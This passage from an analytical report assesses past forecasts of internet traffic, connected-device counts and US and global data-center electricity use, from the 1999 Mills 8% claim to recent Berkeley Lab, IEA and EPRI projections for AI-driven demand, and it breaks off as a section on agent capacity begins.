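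CAIDA showed that a rough bottom-up calculation could have exposed the mistake. Traffic that doubles every 90 days grows by a factor of about 16 million in six years. Even 500 million users, each downloading 1.5 megabits a second around the clock, would generate only 750 trillion bits a second. Most people had slow modems and used them for about an hour a day, at an average of 5,000 bits a second. At that level of use, 500 million users would generate 0.1 trillion bits a second, or about 34,000 terabytes a month, which is near the top of Odlyzko's range for US backbones in 2000. The match is partly luck, since 500 million was a deliberately generous estimate of users worldwide. But no plausible error in the inputs could have accounted for the several-thousandfold difference between actual use and the 750 trillion upper limit.

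### Mobile traffic after the boom

Mobile traffic grew 17-fold between 2012 and 2017, by Cisco's restated figures. Another 17-fold increase would have brought it to about 2,300 exabytes a year in 2022, 2.5 times ITU's estimate. Cisco's bottom-up forecast was within 2% of that estimate. Cisco expected the number of smartphones to grow only 1.6-fold, so most of the growth it forecast had to come from each phone using more data.

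But Cisco's early mobile forecasts were much too high. In 2009 it predicted traffic of 2.2 exabytes a month for 2013, but the later figure was 1.3. The next edition, as Cisco presented it, predicted 3.5 for 2014, and the later figure was 2.4. Mobile internet was so new then that Cisco had little record of how people used it.

Growth has slowed since then, which makes long extrapolations from the boom years look worse. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) puts mobile traffic at 1,500 exabytes in 2025 and its average growth since 2021 at 19% a year. Cisco had assumed growth of 46% a year up to 2022 in its forecast. Continuing at that rate from Cisco's forecast for 2022 would have given about 2,900 exabytes for 2025, nearly twice ITU's estimate, and 19,000 for 2030. If traffic instead grows 19% a year from ITU's 2025 estimate, it will reach only about 3,600 exabytes in 2030.

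Even 19% may be too high for 2030, because mobile growth has been slowing. The forecast also depends on whether people find new uses for mobile data, which can't be predicted from past growth or the number of smartphones.

### Fifty billion devices

Around 2010, the telecom-equipment company Ericsson and then Cisco predicted that 50 billion devices would be online by 2020. They expected most of the growth to come from machines that send data without a person operating them, such as meters, cars and industrial sensors, so the prediction was an early attempt to forecast the number of a new kind of autonomous user.

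The forecast of 50 billion devices in 2020 was too high by a factor of about two. Cisco's 2018 edition counted 18 billion devices in 2017 and expected 28.5 billion in 2022, which implies about 24 billion in 2020. About 11 billion of those would be machine-to-machine connections and 13 billion phones, computers, televisions and other personal devices. Reaching 50 billion with the same number of personal devices would have required 37 billion machine-to-machine connections, more than three times as many as Cisco later expected.

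Cisco's own detailed model already gave reason to doubt the prediction of 50 billion devices in 2020. The 2013 edition forecast about 19 billion devices in 2017, which was close to correct. Reaching 50 billion three years later would have required growth of 38% a year, but the model's forecast growth up to 2017 was only about 10% a year. This more careful forecast covered five years instead of ten and counted machines separately from phones, whose numbers people could already track.

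Even a correct count of machines would have been a poor guide to traffic. In 2017 machines made up 34% of connections but 3% of traffic. The average machine used about 0.6 gigabytes a month and the average personal computer about 36, while a high-definition security camera could upload as much as 300. Counts of agents have the same problem, because an agent that checks an inbox once a day counts the same as one that writes software all night.

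## Data-center power before the AI boom

Few countries published metered totals of the electricity used by data centers, the buildings that house the servers behind online services. Forecasters therefore either counted servers and multiplied by their power use, or scaled up an older estimate in line with internet traffic. For the 2010s, careful counts were far below most of the scaled-up forecasts. But most of the later estimates that seem to confirm those counts also relied on counting servers, and the first well-known count was wrong by a factor of eight.

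### The claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 290 billion kWh a year, about 8% of US electricity. They put the share for all computers and related equipment at 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reproduces the article, along with Mills's emails to one of its critics.

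The 8% was a bottom-up estimate. Mills listed eight kinds of equipment or activity and multiplied units by power and hours of use. For mainframes, the large computers that he assumed ran the biggest websites, the calculation was:

33,000 mainframes × 250 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 72 billion kWh

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research center. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999), they kept this method and most of the unit counts but replaced the inputs they could check, which reduced the total by 88%.

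| Category | Mills, billion kWh | Corrected, billion kWh | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19.2 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | A fifth as many, each using a fifth of the power |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Energy per minute of calls, not an assumed 500 kilowatts each |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000 |
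| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, not 1,000 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 50 to 300 watts, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per computer, not 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills's count of mainframes came from an industry list that included any computer costing more than $350,000, but he gave each one a power draw typical of a supercomputer costing tens of millions. An IBM machine he had named as a modern mainframe drew about 3.2 kilowatts. The lab multiplied that by four to allow for disk drives and other attachments, then added 50 percent for cooling.

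Mills overestimated both the number of web servers and the power each one used. His source had counted websites, and one server can host dozens of them. The lab assumed five sites per server and cut the power per server to a fifth, which together reduced the estimate by a factor of 25. Mills's errors were all overestimates, so they did not cancel out when he added up the eight categories.

Some of the lab's corrections were guesses too, including the five sites per server, and the lab called its results preliminary. But it often chose inputs that favored Mills. For example, it used 200 watts for a computer with its screen and share of a printer, though it considered that figure too high.

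Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, answers the defense Mills gave to Congress. Mills had said that the number of computers in use was growing by over 40 million a year, but that was the number sold, before subtracting the machines people had stopped using. If people buy 40 million computers a year and each lasts four years, the number in use levels off at 160 million, whereas adding up ten years of sales gives 400 million.

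Mills also complained, with some justification, that the lab had criticized his estimate without making its own. The lab later estimated that office, network and telecommunications equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity, compared with his 13%.

Checking the 8% figure against metered electricity sales would have raised doubts about it without any count of computers. Koomey points out that retail electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year after that. If the internet had suddenly begun using 8% of the country's power, growth should have sped up. This check is too coarse to distinguish 1% from 2%, but it makes 8% hard to believe.

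Analysts at five investment banks relied on the forecast that computers would use half of all electricity. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, could find only one basis for it, the assumption that electricity use would keep pace with spending on computers. They found no count of future equipment, so the forecast was not bottom-up. They also found that for computers to use half of the total electricity the government projected for 2010, all other uses would have had to shrink by about a third while the number of households grew 12% and industrial output grew 32%.

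### A more careful count

Berkeley Lab had made its own forecast of electricity use by commercial office equipment in 1995. Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001), in *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S*, compared it with a new estimate for the end of 1999 and found a difference of less than 15%. (Berkeley Lab's *Information Technology and Resource Use*, a summary of the project, gives the year as 2000.)

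The lab used the same method as Mills, with better inputs. It estimated the stock of each device from past shipments and the device's lifetime, then multiplied that stock by measured power use and hours in each mode. For example, it estimated that businesses had 48 million computer displays using 205 kWh a year each, or 9.8 billion kWh a year in total.

The largest errors made actual use higher than forecast. People left computers and printers on at night more often than the lab had expected, and displays drew 85 watts instead of 63. A modeler can measure a display's power in an afternoon, but finding out whether office workers turn off their equipment at night takes a survey, and their habits can change.

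This is good evidence that bottom-up forecasting can work about four years ahead, but the case was favorable. Desktop computers, displays and copiers were common, machines of each type were similar, and offices were already using all three in 1995. The lab knew much less about servers, the machines that fill data centers. It measured several that drew between 50 and 270 watts, and used an average of 75 watts.

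The lab was also checking its own work. The 1999 estimate used the same equipment lifetimes as the 1995 forecast, so an error in them would have affected both figures, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. In 2002, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little separately estimated that commercial office equipment used about 3% of US electricity. Its categories were somewhat broader, but the result still makes Mills's 13% unlikely.

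### The 2007 report to Congress

In 2006 Congress asked the Environmental Protection Agency to study the electricity use of data centers. Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, used this bottom-up formula:

total = (servers × energy per server + disk drives × energy per drive + network ports × energy per port) × overhead factor

An overhead factor of 2 means that for every kWh the computing equipment uses, the building uses another for cooling and power supply. The report estimated that US data centers used 61 billion kWh in 2006, or 1.5% of the country's electricity, and that their use had more than doubled since 2000.

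That total depends heavily on what counts as a data center. An earlier Berkeley Lab study, which drew on utility bills as well as equipment counts, estimated that data centers used no more than 0.12% of US electricity at the end of 2000, or about 4.5 billion kWh. The 2007 report implies nearly 30 billion kWh for 2000, but it also included servers in office closets and back rooms, which probably explains most of the gap.

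The report projected electricity use in 2011 under two baseline scenarios. One extrapolated the trend from 2000 to 2006, and the other accounted for efficiency improvements already under way. Three more scenarios estimated the effect of stronger efforts to save energy.

The outcome was lower than both baselines. Berkeley Lab (2016) announced that electricity use by US data centers had leveled off in 2010 and stayed at just under 2% of the national total. The country uses about 4,000 billion kWh a year, so data centers used at most about 80 billion. The table compares each projection with this upper limit. The report did not include the "No change" benchmark.

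| Projection for 2011 | Billion kWh | Error if actual use was 80 billion kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 124.5 | +56% |
| Current efficiency trends | 107.4 | +34% |
| Better operation of existing equipment | 84 | +5% |
| No change since 2006 | 61 | −24% |
| Best practice | 47 | −41% |
| State of the art | 33 | −58% |

If actual use was below 80 billion, the first three errors were larger and the last three smaller. Bottom-up detail made the forecasts more accurate than extending the trend, because the modelers could see that servers and cooling systems were becoming more efficient. But assuming no growth would have been more accurate than either baseline.

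The closest projection assumed that companies would turn on power-saving features in all suitable servers, remove unused machines and manage the flow of cool air better. The report described its efficiency scenarios as estimates of possible savings, not predictions, so the match is weak evidence of its forecasting accuracy. A reader in 2007 could not have known which scenario to choose.

### Why electricity use stopped growing

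Before about 2010, many companies ran each program on its own server, and most of those servers did very little. Virtualization software lets one physical server do the work of several. For example, ten servers that are each busy 10% of the time and each draw 200 watts use 2,000 watts in all. If one busy server drawing 400 watts can do all their work, electricity use falls by 80%.

Brown and colleagues knew that virtualization let companies consolidate servers. They report that the US Postal Service had eliminated 791 of its 895 servers and was saving 3.5 million kWh a year. They also used a forecast of server shipments that analysts had already lowered, because of virtualization, from 61% growth by 2010 to 39%. But beyond that reduction, their main projection assumed that each remaining server would replace at most 1.08 existing ones by 2011, and their best-practice scenario assumed at most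 two.

Cooling and power supply offered another large saving. The main projection had the overhead factor falling only from 2.0 to 1.9, which would cut total use by 5%. The most efficient scenario reduced the energy used for cooling and power supply by up to 80%, which would lower the factor to 1.2 and cut total use by 40% with no change to the servers.

Companies got both savings when they moved their work from their own server rooms to large cloud facilities. Mytton and Ashtine describe this move as the main reason given for the plateau in worldwide data-center power use. The 2008 recession, which upset electric utilities' forecasts, probably reduced server purchases too.

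These savings could offset fast growth in computing for years, but they were limited. Reducing the overhead factor from 2.0 to 1.2 saves 40%, while going from 1.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible value, would save only 17% of the remaining power. Similarly, a company can combine its idle servers only once. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of flat power use would have missed these limits, whereas a bottom-up model can show how much of each saving is left.

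### Scaling with traffic or counting equipment

Other researchers took an existing estimate of electricity use and scaled it with internet traffic:

future use = present use × growth in traffic × change in energy per unit of traffic

The forecast is very sensitive to how fast energy use per gigabyte falls. If traffic grows 27% a year and energy per gigabyte falls 10% a year, electricity use grows 14% a year and nearly quadruples in a decade. If energy per gigabyte falls 21% a year, electricity use stays flat. Forecasters had estimates of traffic, such as Cisco's, but little reliable data on energy per gigabyte.

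The best-known forecast of this kind came from Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler in 2015. They projected that the world's data centers would use roughly 1,100 billion kWh in 2030 in the best case, 3,000 billion in the expected case and more than 8,000 billion in the worst. Mytton and Ashtine list the worst case as 8,253 billion.

Masanet and colleagues (2020) instead counted servers, storage drives and network equipment. They found that data centers' worldwide electricity use rose only from 194 billion kWh in 2010 to 205 billion in 2018, and projected 210 billion for 2023. Over about a decade, internet traffic grew roughly tenfold and storage capacity by 2,500%. If their count is right, energy per unit of traffic fell by about 90%.

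An earlier forecast allows a fairer comparison than scenarios for 2030. In 2013, Peter Corcoran and Andrae projected data centers' electricity use from 2012 to 2017 at three growth rates. The table compares those rates with the average growth rate in Masanet's count.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Corcoran and Andrae, low | 7.5% | 44% |
| Corcoran and Andrae, expected | 14% | 93% |
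| Corcoran and Andrae, high | 20% | 149% |
| Masanet and colleagues' count | 0.7% | 4% |

By that count, even the low scenario was much too high, so the error was not limited to the worst case that journalists quoted. Mytton and Ashtine say that Corcoran and Andrae explained what they considered when choosing the growth rates but did not show how they calculated them.

The scenarios for 2030 can't be scored yet. The lowest, 1,100 billion kWh, requires growth of 15% a year from Masanet's figure for 2018. That looked far-fetched at the time, but less so since AI began driving up demand. The expected case requires 25% a year and the worst case 36%. If the lowest scenario comes true, it will be because of demand from AI, which was not modeled.

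Masanet's projection for 2023 was also a kind of extrapolation, because it continued recent trends in equipment and efficiency. The small rise it predicted depended on those trends lasting another five years, which a count of past equipment can't establish.

### What the estimates were made from

Mytton and Ashtine traced the sources behind 258 estimates in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021. Nearly 70% of the estimates were global. Only one publication took a top-down approach, scaling up measurements from Sweden to the world, and even it relied partly on equipment statistics.

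Many of the publications relied on the same few sources. Twenty of the 46 cited the market-research firm IDC, which tracks server shipments, and 14 cited Cisco. Koomey's work appeared in 43% of the publications and Andrae's in 22%. If IDC undercounted the servers that large internet companies build for themselves, for example, many apparently separate estimates would all be too low, and extrapolations from them would contain the same error.

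Many of the sources were also hard to check. Only 31% were peer-reviewed, while 38% were reports without peer review. The reviewers found broken links for 11% of the sources, and another 10% of the citations were too vague to follow.

Mytton and Ashtine also criticize the age of the sources, 65% of which dated from 2015 or earlier. This is weaker evidence of a problem, since some of the publications citing them were themselves that old. Age still matters because data on server power use in 2010 are a poor guide to 2020, and extrapolation magnifies any initial error.

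The review examines where the estimates came from and does not say which are most accurate. Even without the five figures above 2,000 billion kWh, the highest and lowest global estimates for the same year differed by about a factor of ten.

### Scoring one count against another

The main weakness in the track record of bottom-up models is circular scoring, which means testing a forecast against an "actual" figure that comes from the same kind of model. Suppose a laboratory forecasts that 10 million servers will draw 300 watts each. Five years later it counts 10 million servers and again assumes 300 watts. The forecast looks perfect, but if the servers draw 450 watts, both figures are a third too low.

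Some of the same people produced the 2007 data-center projection and the later estimate used to check it. Richard Brown, Arman Shehabi and Dale Sartor worked on both the 2007 report and the 2016 report that supplied the outcome. Masanet and Koomey also worked on the 2007 report. This overlap doesn't make the later figures wrong, and the comparison can still expose some errors. It showed that the 2007 projection had failed, because the later estimate used new equipment data in place of the old forecasts. But it can't detect an assumption that stayed the same in both reports.

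Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Germany also estimated the world's data-center energy use from equipment, and his figure for 2020 was about twice Masanet's. Masanet found that energy use rose 6% over eight years. When two careful counts differ this much, a 6% change is too small to treat as established, although a model can measure growth more accurately than the level if its errors stay constant over time.

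The higher extrapolations look implausible even if Hintemann is right that use was about 400 billion kWh in 2020, because it would have to grow 35% a year for ten years to reach 8,253 billion by 2030. But the disagreement does weaken the claim that use was almost flat, which was the counters' main evidence against the extrapolators.

Metered totals avoid this circularity, and Ireland has published them. Mytton and Ashtine report that Ireland's data centers used 1.2 billion kWh in 2015 and 3.0 billion in 2020. Use grew by about 20% a year, the same rate as in Corcoran and Andrae's high scenario for an earlier period. An Irish planner who applied the world growth rate from Masanet's count would have forecast about 1.2 billion kWh for 2020, too low by a factor of 2.4.

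Ireland's growth doesn't disprove a flat world total, because the server rooms that closed when work moved to its new cloud facilities may have been in other countries. But Masanet's count implies that worldwide use rose by about 7 billion kWh in a typical five-year period, and Ireland alone added 1.8 billion, a quarter of that, although it had only about 1.5% of the total. Either use was falling in many other places or the world count missed some growth.

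Berkeley Lab's 2016 report made a similar forecast for the United States. It projected that the number of servers would grow 40% by 2020 while electricity use rose only from about 70 billion kWh in 2014 to 73 billion. Energy use per server, including cooling, would therefore have to fall by more than a quarter.

The lab's 2024 report estimated that data centers used 76 billion kWh in 2018, already above the forecast for 2020, and 176 billion in 2023. If use had grown at a constant rate between those years, it would have been about 106 billion kWh in 2020, and the forecast would have been 31% too low. But growth was speeding up, so the real error was probably smaller.

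The forecast underestimated growth by more than that error suggests. The 2024 report also lowered the estimate for 2014 to about 60 billion kWh, which means use rose by about 27% over the next four years, whereas the lab had expected a 4% rise over six. As with Cisco's traffic forecasts, a starting level that was too high partly offset a growth rate that was too low. The earlier model had treated future servers much like existing ones, but from about 2017 companies were also installing servers with high-power AI chips.

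## Data-center power since the AI boom

Since AI chips ended the plateau in US data centers' electricity use, forecasters have counted either the chips that manufacturers ship or the data centers that developers plan to build. Forecasts based on chip shipments have changed less from one edition to the next, but neither method has been properly tested yet.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

Berkeley Lab counts chips. It published a forecast to 2028 in December 2024, and Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated it and extended it to 2030. The calculation has five steps:

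1. Start with shipments of servers and AI chips. The main source is the market-research firm IDC, whose figures show AI-chip shipments rising from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. Divide the chips among servers, which hold between two and eight each. Yearly shipments of servers with AI chips rise from 1.5 million to 4.4 million.
3. Add up the servers still in use. The lab assumes that servers with AI chips last five years, so the stock in 2030 consists of those shipped from 2026 to 2030.
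4. Estimate each server's average power draw.
5. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an overhead factor for cooling and power supply, which is about 1.14 in buildings that house AI servers.

The fourth step depends on utilization, the share of a server's computing capability in use over the year:

average power = utilization × busy power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

Suppose a server with a maximum rating of 10 kilowatts draws 8 when busy and 2 when idle, and is busy 20% of the time. Its average draw is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kilowatts. With overhead, it uses about 32,000 kWh a year.

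After adding ordinary servers, storage and network equipment, the lab estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. One TWh is a billion kWh. Its main forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh.

Utilities plan in gigawatts, so they have to convert these totals. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 649 TWh is an average of 74 gigawatts. But data centers draw on average only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, because they need backup equipment and room for maintenance. At 50%, they would need to reserve 148 gigawatts. If operators raised the share they use to 60%, 123 gigawatts would be enough. Forecasts of 74, 123 and 148 gigawatts can therefore all describe the same electricity use.

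### The inputs that matter most

Smith and colleagues changed a few inputs at a time to see how far the forecast for 2030 would move.

| Change to the main forecast | TWh in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Higher idle power and utilization for inference | 782 | +20.6% |
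| All low values together | 521 | −19.6% |
| All high values together | 843 | +29.9% |

The largest single change raises idle power from 20% to 30% of the server's maximum and utilization for inference from 20% to 30%, without adding chips. In the example above, the server's average draw would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 kilowatts, or 41%. The average across all AI servers rises only about 28%, because training servers are already busy most of the time.

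Utilization is low because most inference serves people, who tend to use AI at the same times of day, and operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. Agents could raise utilization. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, points out that agents can run continuously without a user waiting for an answer. If companies gave agents work overnight, electricity use would rise without any new servers or grid connections. A forecast based only on the number of installed chips would miss this increase.

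Few people outside the companies that run AI servers can check these inputs. The lab took its figure for idle power, 20% of the maximum, from measurements at a national laboratory. Some industry experts told the lab that idle power might reach 50% because commercial operators keep idle servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20% figure. At 50%, the server in the example would draw 5.6 kilowatts on average, but the lab's range stops at 30%.

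The lab's treatment of server lifetimes is also open to question. A shorter lifetime lowers the forecast only because the lab keeps shipments the same. If companies replaced the servers that failed sooner, electricity use might not fall.

The full range is therefore narrower than the real uncertainty. It also excludes technological breakthroughs, market shocks and shortages of grid power. The top of the range is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 1.8 times for the 2024 report's 2028 range, even though the new forecast looks slightly further ahead.

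### Scoring the 2024 report so far

The December 2024 report forecast that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The lab now expects 464 TWh, close to the middle of that range. Its new estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the earlier report's range for that year.

These results are encouraging, but they compare the lab's older figures with its newer ones, not with meter readings. Both reports use the same model, so an error in idle power, for example, could affect both without showing up in the comparison.

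Extrapolating the trend would have done about as well so far. The 2024 report estimated that electricity use grew from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 18% a year. At that rate, use would be 208 TWh in 2024, 8% above the new estimate, and 408 TWh in 2028, 12% below the new forecast.

The forecast for 2028 also stayed mid-range partly because large revisions to its inputs offset each other. IDC's recent forecasts of AI-chip shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones. But its forecasts of revenue from those chips rose substantially during 2025, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Suppose an old forecast had 20 million chips drawing 0.7 kilowatts each, and a new one has 10 million drawing 1.4 kilowatts each. Both total 14 gigawatts. Updating only the number of chips in the old forecast would halve the total, and updating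 only the power per chip would double it.

IDC also changed its counting unit. It told the lab that it now forecasts future high-end chips as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on how much silicon they contain, so a product with twice as much silicon as a B300 would count as two chips. Since power rises with the amount of silicon, this keeps the count and the power per unit consistent. Part of the fall in forecast shipments may therefore come from the new unit.

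Smith and colleagues also cut the assumed utilization for inference from 40% to a level that reaches only 20% in 2030, which would lower the example server's average draw from 4.4 to 3.2 kilowatts. They added custom AI chips that the earlier report had left out, and IDC raised its forecast of total server shipments in 2028 by 20%, both of which pushed the total up. The new total is close to the old one, but many of the parts are different, so the match is weak evidence that the next forecast will be right.

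Even the chip counts are partly top-down. Analysts estimate total revenue from AI chips and divide it by an average price. If revenue is $300 billion, an average price of $30,000 implies 10 million chips, while $40,000 implies 7.5 million. For the first six months to two years, analysts can base these forecasts partly on orders. After that, they have to guess at products and prices that don't exist yet.

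### A similar model with a much lower forecast

In early 2025 the IEA forecast that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Its method is similar to the lab's: it starts from server shipments and then accounts for idle power, utilization and overhead. Smith and colleagues say the gap between the forecasts shows how much they depend on assumptions about shipments, and note that their own forecast uses newer data.

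Newer data can't fully explain the difference, because the IEA updated its model in April 2026 and its result, 426 TWh, barely changed. The lab's forecast is 52% higher. The table separates electricity for computing equipment from overhead. The lab's computing figures are its totals divided by its average overhead factor.

| US data centers | Berkeley Lab | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2024, TWh | 192 | 183 |
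| Computing equipment in 2024, TWh | 132 | 139 |
| Overhead factor in 2024 | 1.45 | 1.32 |
| Total in 2030, TWh | 649 | 426 |
| Computing equipment in 2030, TWh | 477 | 345 |
| Overhead factor in 2030 | 1.36 | 1.23 |

The lab's and the IEA's totals for 2024 are close partly because the lab estimates less electricity use by computers than the IEA does, but more by cooling and power supply. By 2030 the lab's figures are higher for both. Cooling and power supply account for about a quarter of the 2030 gap, and faster growth in computing equipment accounts for the rest.

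The lab may have counted some of that growth in the wrong country, because it assumes that all the world's custom AI chips go to the United States. Google rents out its own in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. But this can explain only a small part of the 223 TWh gap between the two forecasts. If 15% more custom chips add 15 TWh, all the custom chips together use about 100 TWh, and sending half of them abroad would remove about 50 TWh.

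The two groups also treat shortages differently. The lab does not model limits on supply chains or grid power beyond current trends. The IEA says it left its forecast almost unchanged despite booming investment because such limits make faster growth less likely. Computer memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine.

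Modelers who guessed at the limits on solar power's growth made their forecasts worse. The limits on data centers are easier to measure, which favors the IEA's approach for the next few years. But these limits are temporary, since manufacturers are building new factories, and the IEA thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its forecast.

The IEA reports that the world's data-center electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. This is some evidence that the projection was reliable, but the 2025 figure is also an estimate.

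### Counting projects instead of chips

Utilities and grid operators usually start from the projects that developers bring to them. They need to know where demand will appear, which national chip shipments can't tell them. A careful version of the method is:

expected load = requested capacity × share built × share of the request used × share running by the date

Suppose a developer wants one data center of 500 megawatts and asks three utilities to supply it, to see which can connect it first. The three requests add up to 1,500 megawatts. The developer builds one site, which draws 100 megawatts in its first year and eventually 250. The requests overstate first-year demand by a factor of 15 and eventual demand by a factor of 6.

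Requests for power have grown quickly in Texas. In December 2024, large customers were asking the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for about 63 gigawatts, around three-quarters of it for data centers. By January 2026, the requests exceeded 230 gigawatts, according to the IEA. The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 85 gigawatts.

*Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, by RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, describes how ERCOT compared past requests for power with what happened. Large projects due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and data centers drew only about 50% of the power they had requested. ERCOT now assumes a 180-day delay for projects under contract and counts half of the requested load. Its adjusted forecast for 2030 includes only 37% of all requests.

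This is the best evidence on completion rates, but it predates the surge. Many of the newer requests are probably more speculative, so 50% could be too high for them. In May 2026, Georgia Power's list of possible large customers for 2032 totaled more than 68 gigawatts, about four times the utility's record peak demand. More than 60 gigawatts of that had no binding contract or financial commitment.

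Charging developers who request power is one way to find out which requests are serious. Developers had asked AEP Ohio, a utility, for 30 gigawatts. In 2025 state regulators approved rules that require developers to cover the cost of studies, prove they can pay, and pay a fee if they break a contract. Developers then signed new contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, on top of the 12.2 already under contract. RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third.

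EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives three national forecast scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), based on how many data-center projects developers complete by 2030.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
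| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The range is roughly 380 to 790 TWh, about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 estimates, mainly because developers announced and began many more projects. The IEA's chip-based forecast for the United States barely changed over a similar period. That steadiness doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, since the IEA's solar forecasts were also steady for years while being far too low.

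The lab's 649 TWh falls inside EPRI's range. Because one forecast is based on chips and the other on buildings, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two forecasts that use the same chip data. It is still weak evidence, because the top of EPRI's range is twice the bottom. Both forecasts also depend on continued financing. AI companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for construction, and if lenders lost confidence, both forecasts would be too high.

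A project count can also be too low. Developers can finish a data center in a few years, so some data centers that will be running in 2030 may not have been announced yet. The further ahead a utility forecasts, the more of these it will miss. If it counts only signed contracts, it will exclude more speculative projects but also more real ones.

### Warnings of overestimation, and the planners' reply

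Koomey, who helped refute the claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity, thinks forecasters are exaggerating again. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) summarizes a guide for regulators that he wrote with colleagues. The guide warns that inflated and duplicate connection requests may make forecasts too high, and urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind claims of explosive growth.

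In an August talk, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey (2026) adds that both sides of these requests gain from high numbers, because utilities earn money from new investment and technology companies want power available in case they need it. He quotes the head of Vistra, a power company, who thinks the queues may overstate real demand by a factor of three to five. Koomey also doubts that bigger models will keep bringing enough benefit to justify their cost, and expects customers to use less AI once they have to pay its full price.

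His case is strongest against forecasts that add up connection requests, where Texas and Ohio provide direct evidence. It is weaker against chip counts, because a company that has paid for a chip has good reason to use it. The history he cites is also one-sided, since it covers exaggerated forecasts since 1999 but omits Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast, which he helped write and which was too low for 2020. His broader, more cautious conclusion is that no one can say how much electricity AI will need in a few years.

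Planners reply that building too little can do more harm than building too much. The consulting firm E3 (2025) warns of wasted investment if forecasts are too high, and of congestion and unreliable supply if they are too low. Koomey accepts that blackouts are more dangerous than higher bills. Power plants and transmission lines also take longer to build than data centers, so a utility that waits for certainty may build too late.

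As with the western utilities, that is a reason to build spare capacity, not to raise the central forecast. Suppose a utility thinks new demand is equally likely to be 5 or 10 gigawatts. Each unneeded gigawatt costs customers $1 billion, and each missing gigawatt costs them $3 billion. The expected loss is $2.5 billion if the utility builds 10 gigawatts and $7.5 billion if it builds 5. It should build 10, but its central forecast should still be 7.5. A forecast of AI use based on the utility's building plan would therefore be a third too high.

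### A check against total electricity use

The year 2026 isn't over, and the latest national estimates of data-center electricity use cover 2025. But metered totals for the whole country can still show whether the forecasts are plausible, as they did for the 8% claim in 1999.

In Berkeley Lab's model, data-center electricity use grows 22% in 2025, or 42 TWh, and the IEA estimates a rise of 41 TWh. Total US electricity use grew 2.4% that year, or about 98 TWh, according to Koomey's slides. Data centers would therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the growth.

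The lab's forecast for 2026 is harder to reconcile with total US electricity use. It projects that data-center use will grow another 29%, or about 68 TWh. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that total US use will grow by close to 2%, or about 84 TWh. If both are right, data centers will account for about four-fifths of the increase, leaving little for air conditioning and industry, which the IEA also expects to grow.

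The difference is larger over the whole period to 2030. In the lab's forecast, data centers add an average of 83 TWh a year from 2025, about as much as total US demand would grow at 2% a year. In the IEA's lower forecast, they add 40 TWh a year. That is consistent with the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, which attributes about half of the growth in US demand to data centers.

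The lab avoids this conflict by using a much higher forecast of total demand. It calculates data centers' share from figures published by NERC, the industry body whose forecasts were far too high in the 1970s. Those figures imply that total US electricity use will grow about 5% a year from 2024 to 2030, twice as fast as in 2025. On that basis, 649 TWh is 11.8% of the total. If total use grows 2.4% a year instead, the share is about 14%. The higher total also explains why the lab's high case of 843 TWh is 15.3% of US electricity, while EPRI's smaller figure of 790 TWh is 17%.

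If total use keeps growing by only about 2% a year through 2027, the lab's forecast will probably prove too high. That comparison must include the electricity that data centers generate for themselves as well as what utilities sell. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Twenty gigawatts of plants running constantly would produce 175 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the lab's forecast.

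## How many agents the world's chips could run

The chips that drive data centers' electricity use also limit how many agents can run at once. Some forecasters therefore start from the supply of chips, without estimating how much work people will give to agents. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

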